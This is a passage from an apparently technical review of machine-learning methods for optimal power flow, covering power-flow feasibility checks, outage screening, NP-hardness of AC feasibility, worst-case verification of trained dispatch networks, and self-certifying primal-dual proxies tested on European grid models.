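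The same kind of network did much worse on a heavily loaded version of the 118-bus system with different operating limits, which it had not been trained on. The power flow converged in every case, but the balancing generator violated its limits by an average of 17.2 per unit, or more than 1,700 MW on a 100 MVA base. The dispatch appeared 26% cheaper than the solver's only because it was infeasible. A report of convergence is therefore weak evidence of feasibility unless it also gives the balancing generator's output.

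Papers also differ in what they count as feasible. *FMOPF* (Huang, 2026) reports "full feasibility" on 300 buses for a model that generates many candidate operating points. Its feasibility scores cover line limits and the limits on individual variables but leave out power balance, which has its own column. Up to ten Newton steps reduce the typical mismatch at a bus only from 0.063 to 0.062 per unit, or about 6 MW on a 100 MVA base. The paper also states that a dispatch that violates power balance cannot exist on a physical grid, whatever its cost.

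### A strict test on unfamiliar loads

*Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2026) uses a stricter definition. A dispatch passes only if the power flow converges and every generator, voltage and line is then within its limits. The tolerances are 0.001 per unit for voltages, 0.001 percentage points for line loading, and about 0.1% of the limit for generators.

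They tested three methods on a 14-bus network. DeepOPF predicts some of the variables and reconstructs the rest. PINN, a physics-informed neural network, has the AC equations built into its training. FSNet follows each prediction with a procedure that searches for a feasible point. All three trained on loads within 10% of their normal values and then faced 1,000 cases in each of five scenarios. These are the shares that passed:

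| Test loads | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Light load | 0% | 0% | 94.6% |
| Shifted between regions | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

A user could infer almost nothing about the other scenarios from a high pass rate on familiar loads. The check still worked in all those scenarios because it does not depend on the training data.

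Afrin and Ardakanian also used the check to repair the failures. Their method measures the violations after a power flow, changes the setpoints in the way that would reduce them fastest, and repeats this up to 40 times. Every dispatch passed after the repair. The average time for DeepOPF rose from 33 to 70 milliseconds, compared with 220 for a conventional solver. They tested only one small network and give no guarantee that the repair will always succeed.

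The repair ignores cost. FSNet's repaired dispatches cost on average 10% more than the cheapest solution a conventional solver found from five starting points. With a single starting point, the same solver's solutions cost 13% more than that cheapest solution. AC-OPF can have several locally optimal solutions, so a feasible dispatch from a respected solver can still cost more than necessary.

### How long a power flow takes

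For a learned AC method, the power flow can take much longer than the prediction. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the DC version of the plain neural network, which has no power flow, takes about 0.45 milliseconds per case. The AC version takes 9.6 milliseconds on 30 buses, 11 on 118 and 18 on 300, so a single power flow at these sizes takes roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds.

The time an AC power flow takes depends heavily on its implementation. *Multi-ResNets for Subspace Preconditioning in Constrained Optimization* (2026) reports a method that runs ten Newton power flows per case in a total of 3.74 milliseconds. Arowolo and Cremer needed 466 milliseconds for one power flow on 118 buses. That is longer than the 421 milliseconds they quote from an older paper for solving the entire AC-OPF problem, although the two times come from different computers and software. A slow check can therefore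 erase a speed-up of several thousand times measured on the prediction alone.

Repairing a dispatch takes longer than checking it. The most thorough repair in Liu and colleagues' benchmark passes a failed prediction to an optimisation solver. This takes 0.23 seconds on a 30-bus system and 1.6 seconds on a 300-bus system, where it fails in 108 of 1,000 cases.

*A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (Chen, Knueven and Jones, 2026) reports a similar difference on a European network of 9,241 buses. A neural network corrects a DC dispatch, and a power flow then computes the remaining variables. This method was 40 times faster than Ipopt, a widely used solver, and its dispatch cost 0.6% more. Reactive power still exceeded its limits by up to 0.66 per unit in an average case. Replacing the power flow with an optimisation step that enforces every limit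 reduced the speedup over Ipopt to 1.6 times.

Chen and colleagues suggest using the faster version if the operator can tolerate some excess reactive power. Whether that is safe depends on whether the generators can deliver the extra reactive power. If one can't, the voltage around it will differ from the voltage calculated in the power flow, and the results for nearby lines and buses will also be wrong.

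### Outages multiply the work

Operators normally require a dispatch to survive any single contingency, meaning the loss of one line or generator. Testing the loss of each line in a network with L lines takes L more power flows, as Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026) explain in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*. Such studies typically leave out any line whose loss would split the network in two.

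Suppose the line in the worked example is actually two parallel lines, each with a reactance of 0.2 per unit and a limit of 60 MVA. Each carries 50 MW, so the dispatch passes. If one fails, the angle rises to 11.5 degrees and the other carries all 100 MW, far above its limit. The original power flow does not directly show this overload.

At the speeds in the benchmark, running one power flow per branch would take about two seconds for the 118-bus network, which has 186 branches, and about seven seconds for the 300-bus network, which has 411. The US Midwest case has 33,739 branches. If each power flow took a tenth of a second, running them all would take 56 minutes on one processor. The calculations are independent, so a dozen processors could finish within a five-minute dispatch interval. Checking every pair of outages would take far longer, because 33,739 branches form about 569 million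 pairs.

The results also depend on which outages one counts. Chen and colleagues tested their method on the European network by removing 200 randomly chosen lines one at a time, then did the same with the 200 most heavily loaded lines. The average violations were nearly the same in both tests. But the researchers evaluated only outages for which the DC problem had a solution and the equations in Newton's method were numerically well behaved. The excluded outages, which an operator would most want to know about, made up 11% of the random set and 13% of the heavily loaded set.

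An operator may also respond to an outage by changing generator outputs or disconnecting some load. If the sender of a dispatch includes a planned response for each outage, the recipient can check each response with one power flow, as before. If the sender claims only that some response would work, the recipient has to search for one instead of just checking it.

A power flow describes a steady state. It gives the angle of 5.74 degrees before the loss of a parallel line and 11.5 degrees after it, but not how the generators move in the seconds between. In those seconds, they speed up or slow down, and they may swing too far and lose synchronism with the rest of the grid. Engineers study this transient stability by simulating the generators' motion over time, which requires data on inertia and control systems that a power flow does not use.

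Every step of the check also relies on the network data. Suppose one of the parallel lines has a reactance of 0.1, but the data file lists 0.2. The power flow will show 50 MW on each line. On the real grid, the line with the lower reactance will carry 66.7 MW and exceed its 60 MVA limit. The calculated mismatch is still zero because the calculation uses the wrong value throughout. Only measurements from the grid can reveal this kind of error.

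### Learned contingency screening

Outage studies require many power flows, so researchers have also trained models to predict the results. If engineers use such a model to check a learned dispatch, both the dispatch and the evidence that it is safe are predictions.

Rahman and colleagues train a single neural network to predict the voltages of the intact network, and use it for every line outage. To represent an outage, they keep the failed line in the equations but change the power injected at its two ends so that the rest of the network behaves as if the line were gone. The required change depends on the unknown voltages after the outage, so the method guesses the voltages, calculates the injections, runs the neural network to get new voltages, and repeats until the voltages settle.

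They can certify that this process converges to a single result if each round keeps the voltages within a stated region and brings any two sets of voltages in that region closer together. On the 118-bus network, both conditions held for every outage they tested. The analysis simplifies the line model and assumes that the neural network is exactly right for a grid with no load.

The guarantee covers convergence but not accuracy. If the neural network's voltages are slightly wrong, the process can converge reliably to slightly wrong values. Rahman and colleagues show in tests that the results are accurate, but their certificate does not bound the error for a new case. They also cite a different type of screening model whose guarantee is closer to what an operator needs, because it protects against false negatives, where a dangerous outage is classified as safe.

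One safeguard is to insert the predicted voltages into the AC equations for the network without the failed line. This takes little computation because it uses only the first two steps of the check and needs no Newton iterations. If the mismatch is large, the prediction is wrong, and the operator can run a full power flow for that outage.

A small mismatch is weaker evidence when the grid is under stress. On the worked line, a 1 MW mismatch corresponds to an angle error of 0.06 degrees near 5.74 degrees but 0.33 degrees near 80 degrees, because the curve is flatter there. A sensible screen would run a full power flow for any outage that brings results close to a limit or leaves lines heavily stressed, even if the mismatch is small.

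### Checking a point and finding one

Every test so far starts from a proposed operating point. Deciding whether any feasible point exists for a given demand is a different problem, and for AC networks it is NP-hard. A fast method for every case would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

Lehmann, Grastien and Van Hentenryck (2014), in *AC-Feasibility on Tree Networks is NP-Hard*, proved this for a simple layout, a star with one load at its centre. Their proof starts from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. They build a network with one line for each number, so that the power each line can deliver is proportional to its number. The load requires active and reactive power in exactly the ratio that a line delivers at its largest permitted angle.

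At any angle between zero and this maximum, a line delivers real and reactive power in the wrong ratio. The errors all go in the same direction, so they cannot cancel out. Each line must therefore deliver its full amount or nothing, and the network can serve the load only if some of the numbers add up to the target.

If four lines deliver 4, 7, 9 and 15, a load of 20 is feasible because 4 + 7 + 9 = 20. A load of 21 is infeasible because no combination adds up to 21, even though the lines could deliver 35 in total. Trying all 16 combinations is easy, but 100 lines would have about 10³⁰. Checking a proposed combination is still quick because it takes one addition per line.

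Subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits, because a computer can list every possible total when the numbers are small. Bienstock and Verma (2015), in *Strong NP-hardness of AC power flows feasibility*, proved the stronger result that the AC problem remains hard even when its data contain only short numbers. Their model has no resistance and no limits on reactive power.

The proof covers networks with loops, which matter a great deal in a model without losses. In such a model, if the network has no loops, the power injected at each bus fixes the flow on every line. With loops, the angle differences around each loop must also add up to zero, and the flow on each line depends on the sine of the angle difference across it. A solution can contain irrational numbers, which nobody can write out in full, and this complicates the proof.

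Given these results, nobody should expect a fast method that can always tell whether a demand is infeasible or the solver has merely failed to find a solution. The results concern the hardest cases and do not imply that a typical grid is hard to operate. Solvers routinely find feasible points for large networks.

Newton's method can fail even when the demand is feasible. On the worked line, 5.74 degrees is a solution, but if the method starts at 90 degrees, the curve is flat and the next step is undefined. In Liu and colleagues' heavy-load test, the power flow failed for every dispatch from the benchmark's only graph neural network. Their solver-based repair found feasible dispatches for the same demands, so the failures came from the network's setpoints or the starting guess.

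Rahman and colleagues mention holomorphic embedding, a technique that can determine, with some added computation, whether a power flow has a solution after an outage. The result applies only to one set of setpoints, and other setpoints might still serve the same load.

Labels in training data need similar care. Klamkin and colleagues label a case "infeasible" if the solver failed to solve at least one of the AC, DC and relaxed versions of the problem. This is a practical way to sort millions of cases, but a model trained on those labels would learn to predict solver failures as well as real shortages.

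In the linear model, Farkas' lemma guarantees a short proof for every real shortage. If NP and coNP differ, as is widely believed in complexity theory, no comparable system of short proofs can cover every infeasible AC case. Many individual cases do have short proofs. For example, the line in the worked example can't carry 1,100 MW, because a sine never exceeds 1, which limits the line to 1,000 MW. On larger networks, showing that a relaxation has no solution proves that the original problem has none.

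### Recomputing every entry in a competition

The US research agency ARPA-E used this kind of check in its Grid Optimization Competition. In the first challenge, which ended in 2019, teams wrote software to solve AC-OPF problems that included a list of possible outages. The organisers ran all the programs on the same computers, and a separate program evaluated the solution files.

The evaluation program recomputed the line flows, the mismatch at each bus and the total cost from the submitted voltages and generator outputs. It did this for normal operation and for every listed outage. The teams' software had to supply an operating point for each outage, so the organisers never had to search for one. Mismatches and line overloads were allowed but added a penalty to the cost, while voltage and generator limits were hard constraints.

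The scores used the recomputed cost, which some divisions compared with the best cost any team had achieved. None of the scores used a proved lower bound. A winning team could therefore show that its dispatches had the stated cost and that its competitors had not done better overall, but there might have been a much cheaper dispatch that no team found.

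## Worst-case audits of a trained dispatch network

Every check so far tests one proposed dispatch. Researchers have also tried to check the trained network itself, once, before anyone uses it, by proving a limit on how bad its dispatches can be for any demand in a stated range. This is a form of neural network verification. If the limit is acceptable, the operator can skip the cost check on individual dispatches while demand stays in that range.

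Such a proof is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula. The audit searches for the demand x at which the network's dispatch exceeds the minimum cost by the most:

worst-case excess = max over x of [cost of the network's dispatch at x − lowest possible cost at x]

In the two-bus example, let the demand d at bus B vary from 90 to 200 MW while demand at A stays at 50 MW. The cheapest dispatch fills the line before using G2, so G2 should produce max(0, d − 100). Suppose a trained network computes max(0, 1.2d − 120) instead and G1 covers the rest. At 150 MW this gives 60 MW from G2 and 140 MW from G1, which is the earlier proposal that cost $300 too much. Each megawatt moved from G1 to G2 adds $30, so the excess cost is $6 for every megawatt of d above 100, with a maximum of $600 when d is 200.

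Suppose training also left a small flaw that adds 20 × max(0, d − 199) to the output of G2. At 200 MW the excess doubles to $1,200, but the average over the range rises only from about $273 to $275. A test on 100 random demands would miss the flaw about 40% of the time. Sampling gets much worse with more loads. The 118-bus test system has 99 loads, and if each varies independently and uniformly, the chance that all of them fall in the top tenth of their ranges is 10⁻⁹⁹.

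### Turning the network into constraints

Most networks in these audits consist of ReLU neurons. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The formula for G2 without the flaw is a single ReLU with input a = 1.2d − 120.

An optimisation solver can't handle the kink in this function directly, but it can handle a choice between two straight pieces. Let z be the neuron's output, let L and U be lower and upper bounds on its input, and let b be a variable that must be 0 or 1. Four inequalities then describe the neuron exactly:

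z ≥ 0

z ≥ a

z ≤ U × b

z ≤ a − L × (1 − b)

If b is 0, the first and third constraints force z to be 0, and this satisfies the second only when a is not positive. If b is 1, the second and fourth force z to equal a. In the example, a runs from −12 to 120, so L is −12 and U is 120.

A network with n such neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. To avoid trying them all, solvers first let each b take fractional values, which makes the problem linear and gives an upper bound on the worst case. They then split the problem into cases with b = 0 and b = 1 until the bound is tight enough.

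The fractional version can greatly overstate the neuron's output. At d = 100 the real neuron outputs zero, but with b = 1/11 the inequalities allow 10.9 MW, so the solver has to allow for a $327 excess that does not exist. With loose bounds of −1,000 and 1,000, the inequalities would allow 500 MW. Auditors therefore spend much of their effort tightening L and U. If the range of demand started at 110 MW, a would always be positive and the neuron would need no binary variable.

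Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, used this encoding to audit DC-OPF networks with three layers of 50 neurons. To save time, they fixed the state of every neuron that was always on or always off in their 100,000 training and test samples, which was more than half of all neurons. This makes the proof incomplete, because a fixed neuron might actually switch at a demand outside the samples, and the audit would be wrong at that demand.

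### Two ways to handle the lowest cost

Finding the lowest possible cost is itself a minimisation, so the audit is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation problem inside another. Venzke and his co-authors made it solvable by replacing the inner problem with its optimality conditions. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) did the same in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*.

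For a linear problem, a dispatch is optimal exactly when it is feasible and there are dual values that meet the following conditions. The dual values of the limits can't be negative, the prices and dual values together must account for each generator's cost, and any limit with room to spare must have a dual value of zero. The last condition requires the product of the spare room and the dual value to be zero, which isn't a linear constraint, so a solver for linear constraints needs one binary variable per limit to express it, in addition to those for the neurons.

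Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, showed that none of these conditions is necessary. Their compact form asks the solver to choose a demand x and any feasible dispatch y, and to maximise

cost of the network's dispatch at x − cost of y

The compact form allows every solution of the bilevel form, so its maximum can't be lower. In any solution that attains this maximum, y must be the cheapest dispatch at x, because replacing it with a cheaper one would increase the difference. The bilevel form therefore allows that solution too, and the two forms have the same maximum.

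In the example at d = 200, the flawed network's dispatch costs $9,200. If y takes 110 MW from G2, the difference is $900. If y takes 100 MW instead, the difference rises to $1,200, so maximising the difference makes y the cheapest dispatch without a separate requirement that y be optimal.

On a European test system with 1,354 buses, the compact form has 1,353 binary variables after the solver's simplifications, and the bilevel form has 7,281. The proof also doesn't require the dispatch problem to be linear or convex. Chen, Zhao and their co-authors demonstrated this on the knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Each item is in or out, much as a unit is on or off in unit commitment. They could audit a network for 50 items when values and capacity varied by up to 10%, but the solver ran out of time at 20%.

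### Average and worst-case gaps

These audits found worst cases far above the averages. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis reported the following for ordinary networks whose loads could each vary between 60% and 100% of their maximum:

| Network | Average cost excess | Worst-case cost excess | Worst generator violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 0.15% | 10% | 365 MW |
| 118 buses | 0.65% | 13% | 572 MW |
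| 162 buses | 0.45% | 58% | 1,725 MW |

The networks have no repair step, so their dispatches can break limits, and the cost of an infeasible dispatch is not fully comparable with the minimum cost. Other networks were then trained with a penalty for violating the optimality conditions. On the 162-bus system, the penalty cut the worst generator violation to 696 MW but raised the worst cost excess to 69%.

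Even a large sample can miss the worst case. For the 118-bus system, Venzke and colleagues found an excess cost of at most 0.2% in their 100,000 samples, while the audit found 1.6%. The largest line overload was 16 MW in the samples and 511 MW in the audit. An audit can also rule out overloads, as it did for the 57-bus system, where they reported that no demand in the range could overload a line.

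The worst-case demands lay at the edge of the audited range. Narrowing that range by eight percentage points at each end reduced every worst case on three test systems to below 20% of its original value. This suggests training the network on a wider range of demands than it will serve.

### Where the computation stopped

In 2024, Chen, Zhao and their co-authors tried to extend the audit to larger grids. Their network has repair steps for generator limits and power balance, and the line limits are soft, so the audit covers only cost, including penalties for overloads.

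They let the total demand scale up or down by a percentage u and let each load vary by a further 5% on its own. The solver had 16 processor threads and six hours. These are the average times for the compact form:

| Network | u = 0 | u = 5% | u = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.3 s | 1.1 s | 0.5 s |
| 118 buses | 1.2 s | 12 s | 59 s |
| 300 buses | 63 s | 10,508 s | not solved |
| 1,354 buses | not solved | not solved | not solved |

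The bilevel form took 17,585 seconds for the 300-bus case at 5%. The compact form was therefore a clear improvement, but it did not change which grids could be audited.

If the solver runs out of time, it still returns lower and upper bounds on the worst-case excess. The lower bound is the largest excess it has found at an actual demand, and the upper bound is the smallest limit it has proved. For 1,354 buses at 20%, the best lower bound was about $0.58 million and the upper bound was about $236 million.

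Only the upper end of the bracket is a guarantee, and it is about 400 times the worst excess anyone found. An operator willing to tolerate an excess of $1 million could neither accept nor reject the network on this evidence. The true value is unlikely to be near the middle of the bracket, because the upper end comes from fractional neurons like the one above. The paper attributes the failures to the weakness of this linear relaxation. Phantom outputs can also overload lines in the relaxation, and the penalty for overloads probably accounts for much of the $236 million.

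The lower end can be misleading too. On 300 buses at 20%, the solver found an excess of $582,808, but the true worst case must be at least $651,163. The solver had already proved that figure as the worst case at 5%, and the 20% range includes every demand in the 5% range.

### Searching for bad inputs

Finding a bad demand is easier than proving that no worse one exists. Chen, Zhao and their co-authors looked for bad demands by gradient search. They started from some demand, computed how the excess changes with each load, and took a small step in the direction that increases the excess fastest. If the step left the permitted range, they moved the demand back into it, and then they repeated the process.

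This requires the slope of the lowest cost, which would normally mean solving a dispatch problem at every step. They avoided this by using dual values from 50,000 cases they had already solved. In a DC model with fixed costs and limits, each set of dual values gives a linear function of demand that never exceeds the lowest cost, and the largest of these functions at each demand approximates that cost. In the two-bus example, the larger of 1,000 + 20d and 50d − 2,000 equals the lowest cost over the whole range. The slopes of these two functions, $20 and $50, are the possible prices at B.

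On 300 buses at 1%, the search took seven seconds to find an excess of $562,348, against a proven maximum of $564,263. On 118 buses at 20%, it found only $6,049, when the true maximum was $69,109. A search can get stuck where the slope of the excess is zero. In the two-bus example, a search that starts at 95 MW stays there because the excess and its slope are both zero.

### Training networks that are easier to certify

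Early audits of AC networks were harder. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) reports that an earlier team could not compute the worst line overload within five hours, even with only 39 buses.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used a faster and looser method called bound propagation. It bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines that hold over the whole range of demand, and passes these bounds from layer to layer until they limit the network's output. The calculation is fast enough to repeat during training, so they added the bound on the worst violation to the quantity that training minimises. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) applies a related bounding technique to the dispatch problem itself.

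Of the two designs compared, one predicts generator outputs and the voltages at the generators, and a power flow calculation computes the rest. Bound propagation can't pass through an iterative power flow, so it can only bound violations in the predicted values. The other design predicts the voltage at every bus, and direct formulas then give every flow and output. Bound propagation can therefore bound violations of all the limits, but the dispatch no longer meets the demand at each bus exactly.

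After training, they used a slower and more precise verifier to test whether the violation could exceed a given threshold, and narrowed the threshold by repeated halving. For the second design on 793 buses, the largest violations were:

| Per unit | Test set, ordinary training | Test set, new training | Proven limit, ordinary training | Proven limit, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |
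| Active generation | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Reactive generation | 0.39 | 0.54 | 3,559 | 6.72 |
| Line flow | 0.09 | 0.08 | 38.3 | 2.12 |

The proven limits on violations fell enormously, while the violations on the test set stayed about the same or grew. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the network being easier to analyse rather than behaving better. Giraud et al. attribute the ordinary networks' huge proven limits on generation violations to loose relaxations and the verifier's time limit. A network that is easier to analyse is still useful, because an operator can rely only on what someone has proved. Training time rose moderately, from 20 hours to 28.

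A voltage violation of 0.35 per unit would still be unacceptable on a real grid, where operators usually keep voltages within 5% to 10% of nominal. The paper says the limit may have to fall further before wide deployment. It also suggests that operators can cut generator outputs back to their limits, but this would upset the power balance unless other generators made up the difference.

On the smaller 57-bus system, for example, the new training eliminated line overloads for every demand in the range. None of these results bounds the worst-case cost, because the paper measures cost only on test samples.

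### A network that switches lines off

Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, audited a network with a different task, choosing which lines a utility should switch off when wildfire risk is high. Switching off a line prevents it from starting a fire but may leave customers without power. Finding the best choice for a 118-bus system takes a solver more than 15 hours, so the researchers trained networks to predict it.

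The audit searches for the conditions under which the network's choice of lines leads to the most load shedding. An imagined attacker varies each load by up to 25%, along with the fire risk of the lines and the weight placed on that risk. The network then selects the lines, and a defender adjusts the generators to shed as little load as possible.

The compact form does not work here. The cost audit subtracts the inner minimum, so the maximisation pushes it down. This audit maximises the shed load, so a solver free to pick any feasible defender response would pick one that sheds load needlessly. Chevalier and his co-authors instead relaxed the defender's AC problem to a convex one and replaced that with its dual. By weak duality, any feasible dual values give a lower bound on the load the defender must shed. The dual is a maximisation, so it can be combined with the attacker's problem into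 a single maximisation.

They tested 12 networks with up to 9.6 million parameters, and each search took between about 1 and 31 seconds. They then rounded each network's outputs to on/off decisions and solved the AC problem for the conditions the search had found. The resulting load shedding exceeded the worst of 100 random samples every time, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6 on 14 buses, 2.6 to 3.6 on 24 buses, and 1.2 to 1.4 on 118 buses. The last comparison is less certain because they discarded and redrew random samples for which the solver failed, including cases where the network had switched off many lines.

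In the 14-bus case examined in detail, the attacker mostly raised active demand and lowered reactive demand. Lower reactive demand would normally make a grid easier to run. The paper's explanation is that here it leads the network to switch off more lines, which leaves less capacity for the high active demand. An engineer designing stress tests by hand would probably not have tried this combination.

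The search finds a local maximum, so worse conditions may exist and the method can't certify that a network is safe. It also doesn't show how much of the load shedding is due to the network's mistakes. Some of it may be unavoidable at such high demand, or justified by a lower fire risk. Identifying the mistakes would require comparing the network's decision with the best switching decision for the same conditions.

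### Whether the worst case matters

Klamkin and colleagues object that screening networks by their worst case takes a lot of computation and is "overly pessimistic". They instead check each answer as the network produces it and call a solver when the check fails. A network that makes a large error at one demand in a million would fail a strict audit, but with this check the operator would only occasionally need to run a solver.

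The objection is strongest when the audited range includes demands that can't occur. If every load varies independently, the worst case may combine full demand in one suburb with minimal demand in the next on the same hot afternoon. An audit can exclude such cases by adding constraints that link the loads, as Chen, Zhao and their co-authors did in part with their common scaling factor. The audit also returns the worst demand it found, so an engineer can judge whether it is plausible.

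But a bad answer matters even when it is unlikely. Heat waves, cold snaps and wildfire conditions are rare, but they push demand towards the edge of its range, and mistakes do the most harm then because the grid has little spare capacity. An operator can learn almost nothing about these conditions from an average over ordinary days. The case for an audit is strongest where no solver can quickly replace the network's answer, as with the line-switching decisions that take 15 hours to compute.

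However, the audits have often not covered these conditions. Venzke and his co-authors left out loads above 100% of their reference maximum because the dispatch problem then frequently had no solution without load shedding, which they regarded as abnormal. The proofs also assume a fixed set of lines. If a storm takes one out of service, the optimal dispatch and the line flows change, and a guarantee computed for the intact grid no longer applies.

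## A learned dispatch that carries its own cost bound

Without a useful worst-case guarantee for a trained network, an operator can still check each dispatch separately, provided that a lower bound on the cost comes with it. In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies*, Klamkin and colleagues train two networks for this purpose, one to predict the generator outputs and one to predict the dual values. For each set of demands, their method works as follows:

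1. The first network predicts the outputs, and a repair step turns them into a feasible dispatch.
2. The second network predicts dual values, and a completion step turns them into a valid lower bound.
3. The program computes the certified gap from the dispatch and the bound.
4. If the gap is within the user's tolerance, the program returns the dispatch. If not, a conventional solver finds the cheapest dispatch for these demands.

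The cost of every dispatch the method returns is therefore within the tolerance of the cheapest dispatch's cost, even if the networks predict poorly. Poor predictions only slow the method down, because they send more cases to the solver.

### Repairing both predictions

The last layer of the first network keeps each output p between the generator's minimum and maximum. The total will rarely match demand exactly, so the program applies the proportional repair described earlier. If the total is too low, all outputs rise by the same fraction of their headroom. If it is too high, each output becomes p − ζ (p − minimum), with

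ζ = (predicted total − demand) / (predicted total − minimum total)

On the two-bus network, suppose the model predicts 150 MW from G1 and 70 MW from G2 when demand is 200 MW. The total is 20 MW too high and both minimum outputs are zero, so ζ is 20/220, or about 0.09. The repair lowers G1 to 136.4 MW and G2 to 63.6 MW, and the repaired dispatch costs $5,909.

The repair ignores the lines. The program calculates their flows afterwards and charges the penalty price M for each unit of overload.

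The second network predicts one number λ, which is the price at a reference bus, and one number π for every line. The price at bus i is then

λ + the sum over lines of H × π

where H is the flow on the line when one megawatt enters the network at bus i and leaves at the reference bus. The rest of the bound follows from these prices and the data:

lower bound = sum over buses of (price × demand)
+ sum over generators of min(r × minimum output, r × maximum output)
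− sum over lines of (|π| × line limit)

Here r is the generator's cost minus the price at its bus. If B is the reference bus in the two-bus network, H is 1 for bus A and 0 for bus B. A prediction of λ = 48 and π = −28 gives prices of $20 at A and $48 at B, and a bound of $5,400, the same as in the hand calculation. The certified gap of the repaired dispatch is $509, or 9.4%. The program would return this dispatch if the tolerance were 10% and call the solver if it were 1%.

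Checking a dispatch can take more arithmetic than predicting it. The largest grid in the experiment has 16,049 branches, 1,445 generators and 4,895 loads, so the tables of H for generators and loads have about 102 million entries. If the program stores them in full, computing the flows and the bound takes roughly 125 million multiplications per dispatch. Running the two networks takes only about 7.4 million, roughly one for each of their parameters. Almost all of this work is large matrix products, which a modern graphics processor (GPU) can compute very quickly.

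### The origin of the dual network

The completion step comes from Dual Lagrangian Learning, which Tanneau and Van Hentenryck published in 2024. Until then, most researchers who predicted dual values had used them only to give a solver a better starting point, so the values did not have to satisfy the conditions needed to prove a cost bound.

The completion gives the strongest bound possible with the predicted prices because it never makes both dual values of a generator's limits positive. For G2, which can produce between 0 and 150 MW, adding $1 to both would lower the bound by $150.

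The completion also gives the network fewer numbers to learn. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck compared their method with DC3, a general technique for making a network's outputs satisfy constraints, on simplified knapsack problems with up to 30 constraints and 500 items. DC3 had to predict dual values for the variables' limits as well as for the constraints. Its lower bounds fell short of the true optimum by 20% to 275% on average, compared with 0.07% to 1.93% for Dual Lagrangian Learning. The shortfall grew with the number of constraints, which is a reason for caution on a grid with thousands of lines.

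They also tested production planning problems, where the average shortfall was never above about 1%, but the worst case, a problem with 50 products, was 21.7%. A bound that loose can't certify even a good dispatch, so a solver has to be available for such cases.

### Training on the gap

Klamkin and colleagues train both networks to minimise a single quantity, the average over many demands of

cost of the repaired dispatch − completed lower bound

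The first network can reduce the gap between the dispatch's cost and the lower bound only by finding cheaper dispatches, and the second only by finding higher bounds. The two therefore don't interfere with each other during training, and neither needs examples already solved by a solver. This lets the program generate new demands for every round of training. With 20,480 demands per round and 5,000 rounds, the networks train on about 102 million different cases, each used once.

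The gap also shows how far training has progressed. An average dispatch cost of $5,900 is hard to judge without knowing the minimum. The gap reaches zero only when both networks are perfect, so a small average gap on new demands proves that both work well on those demands. The researchers use the gap to decide when to slow the learning and which version of the networks to keep.

Training uses a smoothed version of the completion formula, because the exact formula has a kink wherever a dual value reaches zero and networks generally learn more easily from smooth functions. After training, the exact formula replaces the smoothed one, since it gives the highest bound for the predicted values.

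A second version of the loss counts only the part of the gap above a target, such as 1%. A dispatch with a gap of 0.8% then adds nothing to the loss, and training concentrates on the cases that would otherwise go to the solver.

The certificate divides the gap between cost and bound by the predicted lower bound, which can't exceed the true minimum. Training instead divides by the midpoint between cost and bound, which would not be safe in a certificate because it can understate the excess. For the earlier $5,800 proposal with a perfect bound of $5,500, the midpoint gives 5.3%, but the true excess is 5.5%, so a user with a tolerance of 5.4% would wrongly accept the proposal.

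### The European experiment

The researchers tested the method on three models of the European transmission grid. Each test had 240,000 demand cases, as many as an hourly simulation of one day with 10,000 scenarios would need:

| Buses | Generators | Branches | Solver, all cases | Networks, all cases | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | 260 | 1,991 | 90.8 s | 0.03 s | 28 min |
| 2,869 | 510 | 4,582 | 199.7 s | 0.09 s | 32 min |
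| 9,241 | 1,445 | 16,049 | 711.2 s | 0.64 s | 70 min |

The networks ran on one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. The solver, an open-source program called HiGHS, ran the simplex method on CPUs. The researchers solved the test cases one by one, then calculated how long 24 CPUs would take if they shared the work perfectly.

The solver used for comparison had an efficient formulation. It first ignores all the line limits, finds the cheapest dispatch, checks the flows, adds the limits of any overloaded lines and solves again. On the two-bus network, the first solution would run G1 at 200 MW and send 150 MW over the line. The solver would then add the line limit and find the right answer on its second solve. On the largest grid, this approach was about 250 times faster than a standard formulation that includes every line limit from the start.

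The next table gives the average speed-up of the whole method, including the solver's share, over several training runs:

| Buses | Tolerance | Speed-up, plain loss | Solver work left | Speed-up, loss with 1% target | Solver work left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | 0.5% | 168 | 0.6% | 1.9 | 53% |
| 1,354 | 1% | 589 | 0.1% | 1,783 | under 0.1% |
| 1,354 | 2% | 1,646 | under 0.1% | 2,164 | under 0.1% |
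| 2,869 | 0.5% | 109 | 0.9% | 50 | 1.9% |
| 2,869 | 1% | 333 | 0.3% | 388 | 0.2% |
| 2,869 | 2% | 1,673 | under 0.1% | 1,799 | under 0.1% |
| 9,241 | 0.5% | 82 | 1.1% | 64 | 1.5% |
| 9,241 | 1% | 707 | under 0.1% | 925 | under 0.1% |
| 9,241 | 2% | 959 | under 0.1% | 1,113 | under 0.1% |

The shares of solver work are estimates from the published times. If a share s of the work remains, the total time is the network time plus s times the full solver time. Dividing by the solver time gives

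s = 1 / speed-up − network time / solver time

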